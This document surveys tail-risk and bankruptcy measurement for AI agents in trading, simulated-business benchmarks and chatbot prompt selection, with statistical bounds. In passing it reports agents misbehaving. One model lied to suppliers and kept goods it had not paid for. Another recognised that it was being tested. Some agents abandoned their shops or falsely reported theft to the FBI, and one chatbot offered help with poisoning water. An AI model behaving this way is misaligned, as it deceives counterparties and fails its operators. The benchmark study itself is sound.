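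Wang tested this by changing the instructions given to one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer might have to choose among prompts like these. Under each prompt, the model traded nine stocks and index funds in the three market periods with two random seeds, and Wang compared the results with those of the standard prompt for the same period and seed. An instruction to keep half the account in cash reduced drawdown the most, by 18.4 points. A rule to hold 30 percent cash when the market looked uncertain or weak reduced it by 9.4 points, about as much as a prompt combining that rule with three other risk rules. None of the prompts improved the model's choice of stocks.

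The effect of this caution on return depended almost entirely on the test period. The 50 percent cash rule raised the return by 24.3 points in the falling market of 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, when shares crashed and then recovered. Averaged over all three periods, the change was 0.1 points. A developer who tested only on 2022 would find that the rule improves both return and drawdown, and would miss how much it can reduce return in other periods.

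The 2020 runs in Wang's main study, which covered six models, also illustrate that maximum drawdown doesn't count the gains an account misses after selling. On average, the agents held 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14 percent at its low in March, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Selling near the bottom protects an account from a deeper fall, but it also means missing the rebound.

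Holding more cash is a less convincing explanation for StockBench's results, because all of its agents returned less than the passive baseline in a separate test on the falling market of January to April 2025. An agent that simply held more cash should have lost less than the baseline. To tell caution from skill, a developer needs to know each policy's drawdown and the average share of its money held in stocks. Wang recommends reporting exposure with every return for the same reason.

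### A portfolio trained on its worst episodes

Real trading records contain few disasters. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds them to a simulated market to compare a policy trained on average results with one trained on bad results. The market offers three risky assets and cash. A high-yield asset earns about 70 percent a year in normal times, but in a disaster it loses 50 to 70 percent in one day and falls further over the next two. A hedge earns 3 percent a year and gains 12 to 26 percent on the day of the disaster. The third asset earns 9.5 percent a year and loses a little in a disaster. Cash can make up at most 10 percent of the portfolio, so a cautious policy can't avoid risk by holding only cash. The policy's inputs are recent returns and its own drawdown, which give no warning of a disaster.

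A disaster struck 10 percent of the training episodes and 35 percent of the deployment episodes. The deployment episodes lasted 160 days, twice as long as the training episodes, so the disaster rate per day roughly doubled. One policy learned to maximize the mean logarithm of final wealth, and the other the average over the worst 20 percent of each batch of episodes (a CVaR). In training, episodes with disasters can make up about half of that 20 percent, so they count about five times as much as they do in the mean.

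| Result over 1,280 deployment runs | Trained on the mean | Trained on the worst 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Average share in the high-yield asset | 70.2% | 16.0% |
| Mean return | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Runs that lost money | 35.3% | 0.5% |
| Runs with a drawdown above 20 percent | 35.4% | 0% |
| Mean maximum drawdown | 18.9% | 2.2% |

The mean-trained policy had a large drawdown about as often as a disaster occurred. The tail-trained policy avoided this, but its mean return was 3.9 points lower, or 27 percent less than the mean-trained policy's. Part of the gap comes from the change in the disaster rate, because a policy trained on the mean at the higher rate would probably have held less of the high-yield asset.

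Parmas and colleagues trained neither policy on drawdown, but the tail-trained one had much smaller drawdowns because the same event causes both the deep falls and the poor final results in this market. The account that went from 150 to 90 and ended at 160 had a deep fall without a poor final result, so training on final wealth would have done nothing to prevent the fall.

### Quiet test periods

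Now suppose a developer tests each of the two portfolio policies on one 160-day record. At the deployment rate, there is a 65 percent chance that the record contains no disaster. Based on the published market parameters and average portfolio weights, the mean-trained policy should return about 38 percent on a record without a disaster, with a maximum drawdown of about 3 percent. The tail-trained policy should return about 10 percent, with a drawdown of about 2 percent. The developer would very likely accept one extra point of drawdown for 28 points of return and deploy the mean-trained policy, which loses a large part of its money in a disaster.

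A policy with rare large losses can even rank first on maximum drawdown. For example, a policy might earn 0.1 percent a day but have a one-in-1,000 chance each day of losing 60 percent, much like a seller of disaster insurance. It has a 78 percent chance of going 250 days without a loss, in which case its record shows a 28 percent gain and no drawdown. An ordinary share portfolio would usually have fallen by more than 10 percent at some point in that period. Over 1,000 days, the policy's chance of at least one 60 percent loss is 63 percent. Maximum drawdown misses this risk when the record contains no such loss, just as the sample CVaR of policy A did in a test without failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their four-month window may miss rare but important market events that could change the rankings.

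One response is to add the missing events to the test. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) has agents operate for years of simulated time in constructed continuations of a shared history. These continuations give each agent more than one record and can include crashes that never happened. But whoever builds them also chooses how often crashes occur, and that choice can affect the ranking. In the market of Parmas and colleagues, the mean-trained policy's lead in average return shrinks from about 28 points with no disasters to 3.9 points at a disaster rate of 35 percent. By the same rough calculation, the lead disappears at about 40 percent.

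## Language-model agents running a simulated business: mean profit, worst run and bankruptcy

Several benchmarks have a language model run a simulated business for months or a year, and developers can use the results to choose between models. The return is the money at the end of a run, and ruin is bankruptcy. A business that can't pay its bills closes, whereas a trading account can recover from a large loss. Long runs are expensive, so the benchmark teams usually make only three to six per model.

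*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, is an early test of this kind. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. It has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. The first results covered nine models, all since superseded, and one person who did the task once.

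| Model (early 2025) | Mean net worth | Worst observed run | Rank by mean | Rank by worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 5 | 1 (tied) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 6 | 8 |
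| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 9 | 6 |
| Human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 | – | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned almost four times as much on average as Gemini 1.5 Flash, but their worst runs tied. Sonnet made a profit in three of its five runs, and the published figures imply that those three averaged about $3,375. Flash had one good run, which must have ended between about $860 and $955, and four that failed within days without a sale. o3-mini made a profit in four of its five runs, one more than Sonnet, but it ranks second by mean profit and fifth by worst run.

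Most failures started when an agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of an order's delivery date, before the goods had arrived. The agent then treated the resulting error as a crisis, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent announced that the business had closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as theft.

### A good minimum for doing nothing

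Sonnet's $476 is the starting $500 less twelve daily fees. Simulated time moves forward only when the agent uses a tool, so once the agent refused to continue, it stopped paying fees. An agent that never used a tool would have ended every run with the full $500 and ranked above all nine models on the worst observed run.

An agent that keeps trying and fails loses more money than one that quits early. o3-mini kept one run going for 222 simulated days, and an agent that paid the fee for that long without selling anything would have only $56 left. Judging agents by their worst observed run therefore favours those that give up early. To correct for this, a developer could compare each run with an idle agent over the same number of days, or consider only policies whose mean exceeds some minimum.

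The minimum net worth doesn't reliably show bankruptcy either. Backlund and Petersson write that every model went bankrupt in some runs, yet the lowest net worth in the table is $157.25. Unsold stock counts towards net worth, but an agent can't pay the daily fee with it, so an agent can run out of cash and still have a positive score.

### More runs, lower minimum

The lowest profit observed can only stay the same or fall as the developer makes more runs. If a policy fails with probability 0.1, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 10 percent in one run, 41 percent in five and 88 percent in twenty. As with maximum drawdown, a policy can look riskier only because it was tested more.

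The human baseline benefits from having only one run. If a person and a model had exactly the same distribution of results, the worst of the model's five runs would be lower than the person's single run five times out of six. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge the problem but expect human results to vary much less. Gemini 2.0 Pro may have had the same advantage over the other models, since its mean and minimum are identical for both net worth and units sold, as they would be if it had only one run.

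The worst of five runs is also a poor guide to rare disasters. On average it falls at about the 17th percentile of a policy's results, and it has only a 23 percent chance of being in the worst 5 percent. A developer with twenty runs of one policy and five of another can at least compare their worst runs fairly by averaging the lowest results from every possible group of five among the twenty.

### Requiring every run to succeed

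A related measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, credit it to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a pass^5 of 0.9^5, or 0.59, which is also the probability that the worst of five runs succeeds. Extra testing can lower the worst observed result, but it improves the estimate of pass^k without pushing it down, because k is fixed.

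The estimate of pass^k from n runs is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. If success in Vending-Bench means ending with more than $500, o3-mini succeeded in four of its five runs. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs then contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 0.6. Sonnet succeeded in three runs, which gives three such pairs and an estimate of 0.3. With only five runs, the estimated pass^5 can only be zero or one, and it is zero for both models because each failed at least once.

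On a single task, pass^k ranks agents in the same order as their success rates, and the order can differ only across several tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 0.59, while one that always succeeds on 85 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^5 of 0.85. Pass^k also doesn't measure the size of a failure, so a run that ends at $476 and a bankruptcy count equally as failures.

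### Vending-Bench 2

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries, wholesalers that go out of business and customers who demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year, and only the final bank balance counts. Doing nothing no longer works, because an idle agent runs out of its $500 after 250 days, goes bankrupt and scores zero.

The headline score is still a mean, normally over five runs. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $16,484, GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 and Claude Fable 5.2, in twelfth place, at $9,628. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports means over six runs of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.3, an older model, lost nearly all of its starting money, with a mean of $35.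 The best of these means is about a quarter of the $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn in a year, according to an Andon Labs estimate quoted by Epoch AI.

Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it missed bulk discounts and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. 新智元 also reports that the model recognized the test and suspected that a supplier's closure was staged. Caution like this lowers the mean, but the published averages don't show whether it raises the worst result.

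None of the top ten models on the September leaderboard had a run that ended at zero. Each model's average has an unlabelled ± figure, which is small enough to rule this out whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. If one run in five had ended at zero, the other four would have averaged 1.25 times the mean, so the standard deviation would be at least half the mean and the standard error at least 22 percent of it. The largest ± among the ten, for Claude Opus 5, is 19 percent of the mean.

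A developer who cares about spread might still choose differently from the leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181, so the older model's mean was 2 percent lower and its ± figure was 44 percent smaller. But each model had only five runs. If results are roughly bell-shaped, the ± figures of two models with the same true spread would differ by at least this much almost three times in ten.

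Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier might sue or stop delivering, so this behaviour could cause rare, large losses that the simulation leaves out. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of a year in online retail, scores one such risk, fraud, separately. Of its 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, about 14 times the starting money, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at avoiding fraud and finished near the middle on money.

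### Bankruptcies in YC-Bench

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of bankruptcies for each model. An agent spends a simulated year running a startup with eight employees and $200,000, choosing contracts and assigning staff to them. About a third of the clients are hostile. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the agreed amount, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Salaries rise with every completed job, and the run ends if funds drop below zero. This setup closely resembles the insurer's model of ruin, which has a reserve, regular income and occasional large losses.

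Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each averaged more than $1 million and never went bankrupt in three runs. Six of the other nine models each went bankrupt in two of their three runs. A failure to identify hostile clients caused nearly half of the bankruptcies, according to He and colleagues.

Ranking by bankruptcies instead of mean funds reverses the order of only one pair of models. Kimi-K2.5 came fourth on the mean with one bankruptcy, and Gemini 3 Flash came fifth, at $394,000, with none. That reversal depends on a single run. If the two models were equally risky, the one bankruptcy among their six runs would have been as likely to happen to either. Flash also accepted 12 jobs from hostile clients and failed all of them, but it earned enough from other jobs to cover the losses.

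The bankruptcy counts alone can't separate any two of the 12 models with much confidence. The largest difference between two models in the published results is two bankruptcies to none. If two equally risky models had three runs each and two bankruptcies between them, there would be a one-in-five chance that both bankruptcies fell on a model named in advance.

Models with the same number of bankruptcies can have very different means. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each went bankrupt twice, but they averaged $103,000 and $14,000 respectively. Sonnet's surviving run must have ended with at least $309,000, while Grok's probably ended well below the starting $200,000. An operator who had to choose between them would prefer Sonnet.

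Bankruptcy is also common in longer simulations. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents run a startup for 500 days, and most leading models struggled to finish without going bankrupt.

### Spread between runs in MerchantBench

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online shop for a simulated year, using demand data for 98,843 real products. Each model was tested with two agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. ReAct is a minimal framework, and Hermes adds planning, stored skills and code execution. Each of the 16 model-framework pairs had three runs. A shop starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and it closes if unpaid fines use up the deposit. The main results include the fines but not the number of closures, so the spread across runs is a better guide to risk here.

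Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes had the highest mean profit, 59,460 yuan, but its standard deviation was 55.1 percent of that mean. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct averaged 40,890 yuan, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percent of its mean. A developer who chose the steadier combination would get an average profit 31 percent lower.

It is less clear whether that would also give a better worst run. With three runs, the mean and standard deviation put Qwen's worst result between about 13,000 and 41,000 yuan, and Sol's between about 39,000 and 40,000. Qwen's worst run was probably lower, perhaps much lower. But one exceptionally good run can also cause a large spread, and Qwen with Hermes produced the most profitable run of all 48. A developer would need the individual results to know whether Qwen's spread came from a very bad run or a very good one.

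A shop can also fail without going bankrupt. In one run with the Hermes framework, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. In another, Qwen3.7-Max treated day 285 as the end of the year and stopped replacing products with 83 days left. A count of bankruptcies would include neither run, although an owner would probably see both as serious failures.

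### What three to five runs can establish about ruin

A few runs can show that a model's risk of bankruptcy is high, but not that it is low. Two bankruptcies in three runs show, at 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is above about 14 percent, which may be enough to reject a model. At the same confidence, three runs without a bankruptcy rule out only rates above 63 percent. Ruling out rarer failures takes far more runs, as with the humanoid controllers. The last column below gives the cost of those runs, based on the $810 in model fees that Andon Labs reports for a year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Astra.

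| Runs, all without a bankruptcy | Highest bankruptcy rate still possible at 95% confidence | Cost with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | $2,430 |
| 5 | 45% | $4,050 |
| 20 | 14% | $16,200 |
| 59 | 5% | $47,790 |
| 299 | 1% | $242,190 |

GPT-6 Sol costs $104 a run, so the same 299 runs would cost about $31,000. A company about to give an agent control of a real business might be able to afford that, but a benchmark team comparing dozens of models probably couldn't.

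Pooling results across models helps only a little. The three best YC-Bench models had nine runs between them without a bankruptcy, which is still consistent with an average bankruptcy rate of up to 28 percent. The ten leading models on the September Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard had 50 such runs, which would lower that limit to about 6 percent. But those models made the top ten because their averages were high, and a bankrupt run makes a model less likely to get there, so the pooled limit is too low. It is also weak evidence about any one model's bankruptcy rate.

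### Reliability metrics proposed in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics for the reliability of agents, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. None of the twelve metrics is a quantile or a CVaR. They measure the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and one that fails 90 percent of the time both score 0.64. Because this score measures consistency separately from ability, a developer can't use it alone to choose an agent.

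Rabanser and colleagues define their safety score as one minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of a violation, which makes it an expected value. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that causes the mildest kind in 4 percent. They recognize the danger of averaging. They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon", leave the safety score out of the overall reliability score, and recommend treating it as a hard constraint.

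Of the twelve metrics, the average severity of a violation is the closest to CVaR, since it averages only over bad outcomes. But CVaR uses the same fraction of runs for every policy, while this metric uses however many runs contained a violation. Consider an agent that causes severe harm once in 100 tasks. If it also starts causing mild harm in nine others, its average severity falls from 1 to 0.325, which looks like an improvement even though the agent has become worse. The combined safety score correctly drops, from 0.99 to about 0.97.

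*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, argues for measuring the tail more directly. It describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. Yet the question it lists under safety covers the probability of a violation but not its severity.

Andon Labs offers a simpler alternative on its leaderboard, the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. Four runs ending at $12,000 and one at $100 have an ordinary mean of $9,620 but a geometric mean of about $4,600, so a model that always ended at $8,000 would rank higher. A single run that ends at zero reduces the geometric mean to zero, so a model that goes bankrupt in one run out of five ranks the same as one that goes bankrupt in all five.

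## Chatbot prompts chosen by a guaranteed bound on their worst responses

A chatbot's answer to one question costs far less than a run of a simulated business, which can cost hundreds of dollars, so a developer can test each candidate on thousands of questions. With that much data, the developer can go beyond estimating the tail and compute an upper limit on the bad outcomes that holds with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) did this for system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's message. It uses losses between 0 and 1, so higher is worse here, and the tail is the worst α fraction of responses.

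### Screening by the tail, then choosing by the mean

The method starts with a list of candidate prompts and a validation set, a sample of questions like those users will ask. The model answers every question under every prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a loss, such as its toxicity. From each prompt's losses, the developer computes an upper bound on a chosen measure of risk, such as VaR or CVaR, and discards every prompt whose bound is above a limit fixed in advance. The developer then deploys the remaining prompt with the highest average helpfulness.

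Under this rule, extra helpfulness can't make up for exceeding the toxicity limit, and a prompt far below the limit gets no credit for it. That suits an operator who can say how much toxicity is tolerable but not how to weigh toxicity against helpfulness.

The bounds have to hold for all the candidates at once. If each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 is wrong is 72 percent. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of candidates, so each of the 25 bounds gets an error probability of 0.2 percent. The chance that any of them is wrong is then at most 5 percent, whether or not the errors are independent. So with at least 95 percent probability, the bound for the chosen prompt holds along with the rest, even though choosing the best-looking candidate makes its raw estimate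 too optimistic. The developer can therefore use the same answers for both stages.

### Tests on chat, code and medical questions

In the chat test, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11.3 billion parameters, on 3,500 questions. One program scored the responses for toxicity and another for helpfulness. To pass, a prompt had to keep toxicity at or below 0.05 in at least 92.5 percent of responses, with 95 percent confidence. On new questions, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit, while the most helpful of the prompts that had passed met it. A developer would have struggled to guess this from the wording, since both prompts introduce a helpful chatbot, and one also asks for wisdom and friendliness while the other asks for positivity and kindness.

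With the most helpful prompt, the model's response at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested bombing a roller coaster. With the prompt chosen using the bound, the response at that percentile was a harmless definition of a honky-tonk, and the model refused to answer the roller-coaster question.

Because the guarantee is a bound on VaR, the most toxic 7.5 percent of responses could have an average toxicity as high as 1. The guarantee also covers only what the toxicity scorer measures. The scorer reads the answer without the question, so it can miss a polite answer to a dangerous request. In one published example, a user asks how to poison a water supply and the chatbot offers to help in inoffensive language.

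The code test used one fixed prompt instead of choosing among several. CodeLlama-7b made ten attempts at each short Python problem, and the loss was 1 if all ten failed and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trials with 500 validation problems each, the bound on the mean loss was close to the error rate on the remaining problems. Using the bound required no tradeoff, because it only added information about a prompt the developer would have used anyway.

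For medical questions, Falcon 40B Instruct summarized patients' messages for doctors. Here the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, had to stay below 0.33 on the basis of 500 validation messages. The prompt selected under this limit was not the one with the best average summaries. A low Gini coefficient means that losses are spread evenly, but the worst losses can still be large. A prompt that produced equally bad summaries for every patient would have a coefficient of zero, the best possible value.

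Zollo and colleagues plot the trade-off in the chat and medical tests but don't state how much the selected prompts reduced average helpfulness or summary quality.

### A bound on CVaR from a band around the distribution

None of these tests puts a bound on CVaR, but the method allows it. The mathematics comes from Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*. Let F(x) be the true fraction of responses with a loss of at most x, and let Fₙ(x) be the fraction observed among n responses. By a classical result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that Fₙ(x) exceeds F(x) by no more than e at every x, where

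e = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For losses, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev becomes

CVaR = the minimum over z of { z + E[max(L − z, 0)] / α }

where L is the loss of one response. The expected excess over z equals the area between the curve F and the line at height 1, from z to the largest possible loss. Losses stop at 1, so this area is at most 1 wide, and lowering the curve by e everywhere adds at most e to it. After division by α, the true CVaR can exceed the sample CVaR by at most e/α.

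With 1,000 responses and 95 percent confidence, e is 0.039. At a tail level of 10 percent, the error can therefore reach 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the mean (α = 1), the error from the same data is at most 0.039.

| Tail level | Candidates tested together | Largest error with 1,000 responses each | Responses each for an error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.39 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 25 | 0.56 | 31,000 |
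| 1% | 1 | no useful bound | 1.5 million |
| 1% | 25 | no useful bound | 3.1 million |

Testing more candidates widens the band slowly, because its width depends on their number only through the square root of a logarithm. The band is 44 percent wider for 25 candidates than for one, and 2.4 times as wide for a million. The tail level α has a much larger effect, since dividing it by ten multiplies the number of responses needed for the same width by a hundred.

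The reason is that the band allows a share e of all responses to be worse than anything in the sample, and the bound counts them at the maximum loss of 1. Suppose the worst 100 of 1,000 responses all had a toxicity of 0.2. Here e is 3.9 percent, so at a tail level of 10 percent, the bound assigns a loss of 1 to 39 percent of the tail and 0.2 to the rest, which gives 0.51. At a tail level of 1 percent, e is larger than the whole tail, so the bound is 1 even if every response in the sample had a loss of zero.

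### Narrower bands in the tail

The DKW band is equally wide everywhere, but the data are much more informative about some parts of the distribution than others. If 1,000 responses are sorted from lowest to highest loss, the fraction of all possible responses that are no worse than the 500th has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. For the 990th, it is only 0.3 points. A band of constant width has to be wide enough for the middle, so most of its width in the tail is unnecessary.

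The Berk-Jones band gives each position its own width, chosen so that every position is equally likely to fall outside the band. With 1,000 responses and 95 percent confidence, it limits the share of responses worse than the worst one observed to less than 1 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for DKW. Snell and colleagues also developed a truncated version for CVaR. It ignores the positions below the tail, which don't affect CVaR, and applies the whole permitted chance of error to the positions that do.

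The bands were compared on a photo-labelling task. The candidates were 500 thresholds for deciding which labels to attach to an image, the validation set had 500 images, and the criterion was CVaR at 10 percent.

| Band | Guaranteed CVaR | Actual CVaR of the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DKW, applied to 50 separate quantiles | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (equal width) | 0.971 | 0.228 |
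| Berk-Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The equal-width result agrees with the simple formula, which gives e/α = 0.96 for 500 images and 500 candidates. A weak bound can also lead to a bad choice. When the best guarantee is 1, all 500 thresholds must have tied, and the one selected had an actual CVaR more than twice that of the others in the table. Even the tightest guarantee was about double the true CVaR, and none of the CVaR guarantees failed in 1,000 trials, although the confidence level allowed up to 50 failures. The guarantees are this conservative partly because the Bonferroni correction is too strict when candidates are similar and tend to fail on the same images.

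At a tail level of 1 percent, better bands help but can't remove the difficulty. A prompt that gives a maximally toxic answer 0.3 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of producing 1,000 clean responses in a row. The toxic answers would make up 30 percent of its worst 1 percent, so no method that works for every distribution can use 1,000 clean responses to guarantee a CVaR below about 0.3 with 95 percent confidence. With 25 candidates and the Bonferroni correction, that limit rises to 0.62. Guaranteeing a CVaR of 0.05 for a single prompt would take about 6,000 responses, all with zero loss.

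### The price of the lowest tail bound

A developer could skip the second stage and take the candidate with the lowest bound on CVaR. Snell and colleagues measured how this affects the mean on three labelling tasks. The figures below are guaranteed upper limits, computed with the Berk-Jones band.

| Task | Limit on mean loss, chosen by mean | Limit on mean loss, chosen by CVaR | Limit on CVaR, chosen by mean | Limit on CVaR, chosen by CVaR |
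|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photos | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.472 | 0.453 |
| Image categories | 0.156 | 0.353 | 0.664 | 0.627 |
| Emotions in text | 0.147 | 0.241 | 0.700 | 0.570 |

On image categories, choosing by CVaR lowered the limit on CVaR by 6 percent but more than doubled the limit on the mean. Choosing thresholds by a range of high quantiles instead gave limits of 0.647 for CVaR and 0.200 for the mean. Accepting a CVaR limit 0.02 above the lowest one therefore avoided about three quarters of the increase in the limit on the mean. Screening candidates by a CVaR limit and then choosing the one with the best mean can exploit this, because candidates that barely pass the screen remain eligible.

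The limit can also be too strict for every candidate. When Zollo and colleagues tried news summarization with LLaMA 2 7B, the losses were already between 0.80 and 0.85, so the bounds on the tail were too close to 1 to be informative. The developer can then improve the model or let it decline some requests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum share it must decline. If the average loss is μ and the target for the average over answered requests is a lower value t, that share is (μ − t)/(1 − t). With an average loss of 0.24 and a target of 0.10, the model must decline at least 15.6 percent of requests, whatever statistical method is used.

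### Tighter bounds and adaptive search in 2025 and 2026

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, replaced the band around the whole distribution with an error estimate for CVaR itself. They used it to set a toxicity filter for LLaMA 2 7B, which generates answers until one passes the filter. With 6,000 prompts for calibration, the filter kept CVaR under the limit and needed fewer attempts per answer than filters set by DKW or Berk-Jones. But the guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration sample grows toward infinity. When Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 200 calibration examples in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, it kept CVaR under the limit in only 84 percent of trials, less than its stated confidence.

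Their own method has a guarantee for finite samples. It considers all the equally likely ways future losses could fall between the calibration losses, and counts each future loss at the top of its interval. On a photo-labelling task, a system that met the CVaR limit attached an average of 3.3 labels per image, compared with 6.8 under the truncated Berk-Jones band. The limit held in 96 percent of trials. The method needs no correction for testing many values because it tunes a single threshold, and the loss only falls as that threshold moves in one direction. Prompts have no such order, so a developer comparing them would still need the correction.

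The Bonferroni correction also requires the developer to fix the list of candidates before looking at the validation results. In practice, people rewrite a prompt after seeing where it failed, so the new prompt is partly fitted to the data that should test it. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) covers both fixed lists and rewritten prompts, for prompts that turn a language model into a filter against attacks. The filter must miss no more than a chosen share of attacks, and among the prompts certified to meet that limit, the developer picks the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

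For a fixed list of prompts, the guarantee comes from the exact binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction. With 20 prompts and 95 percent confidence, a prompt that stops every attack in the test must be tested on 117 attacks before its miss rate is certified to be at most 5 percent, and on 597 for 1 percent. Each attack is either missed, for a loss of 1, or stopped, for a loss of 0, so the miss rate also determines the CVaR. A prompt that misses 1 percent of attacks has an average loss of 0.1 over the worst tenth of them.

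When prompts are rewritten during the search, the search program receives very little information about the certification data. It first computes a bound from separate training data. If the certification data support that bound, the program receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out. On four datasets of attacks and data leaks, the selected prompts consistently met the target on held-out tests, and they let through more harmless requests when the permitted miss rate was higher.

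### Estimating the tail of a policy that was never run

Sometimes a developer has records from an older policy but can't test a new one because a trial would be unethical or too expensive. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses such records to estimate the new policy's whole distribution of rewards. In a contextual bandit, the policy makes one decision per case. For example, it sees a patient's test results, picks a treatment and receives a reward that reflects the patient's health. Higher rewards are better, so the bad tail is again the lower one.

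The method reweights the records much as importance sampling reweighted the humanoid's starts. Each record gets the weight

w = (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the old policy took it)

and the estimated distribution function is

F(t) = (1/n) × the sum of w over all records with a reward of at most t

The estimate can exceed 1 when the weights are large, so Huang and colleagues cap it at 1. The developer can then compute the mean, the CVaR and other measures from the same curve. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error of e in the curve again means an error of at most e/α in the CVaR.

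Large weights are a problem because they leave few records to represent many outcomes. Suppose the new policy always gives a treatment that the old one gave to 5 percent of patients, whatever their condition. Those patients' records have a weight of 20 and all the others have a weight of zero, so only about 50 of 1,000 records are useful. Each represents about 2 percent of the new policy's outcomes. A single bad outcome would make up about a fifth of the worst 10 percent, and it would more than fill the worst 1 percent. If the old policy never gave the treatment, the records contain no information about it.

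The guaranteed band widens in proportion to the largest weight:

e = √(8 × (largest weight)² × ln(4/δ) / n)

If the largest weight is 20, matching the 0.039 band from 1,000 direct tests would take about 9 million records. A second version of the bound uses the average squared weight, which is also 20 in this example, and would require about half a million records.

A model that predicts rewards can reduce the variance. The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions and uses the weighted records only to correct their errors, so large weights add less variance when the model is good. On one dataset, this estimator needed about a tenth as many records as plain reweighting for the same accuracy. On another, it did worse with small samples because the model was poor. These were mild tests, since the old policy followed the new one a tenth of the time, which keeps every weight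 below 10, and the CVaR covered the worst half of outcomes. The method also handles only single decisions. Over 20 decisions, the weights multiply, so a weight of 2 at each step becomes about a million.

### When the users change

All these guarantees apply only to cases like those in the validation data. Suppose 1 percent of validation questions are hostile, and a prompt's answers have a toxicity of 0.6 on those and zero on the rest. The prompt's CVaR at 10 percent is 0.06. If the share of hostile questions rises to 8 percent after release, the CVaR rises to 0.48, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

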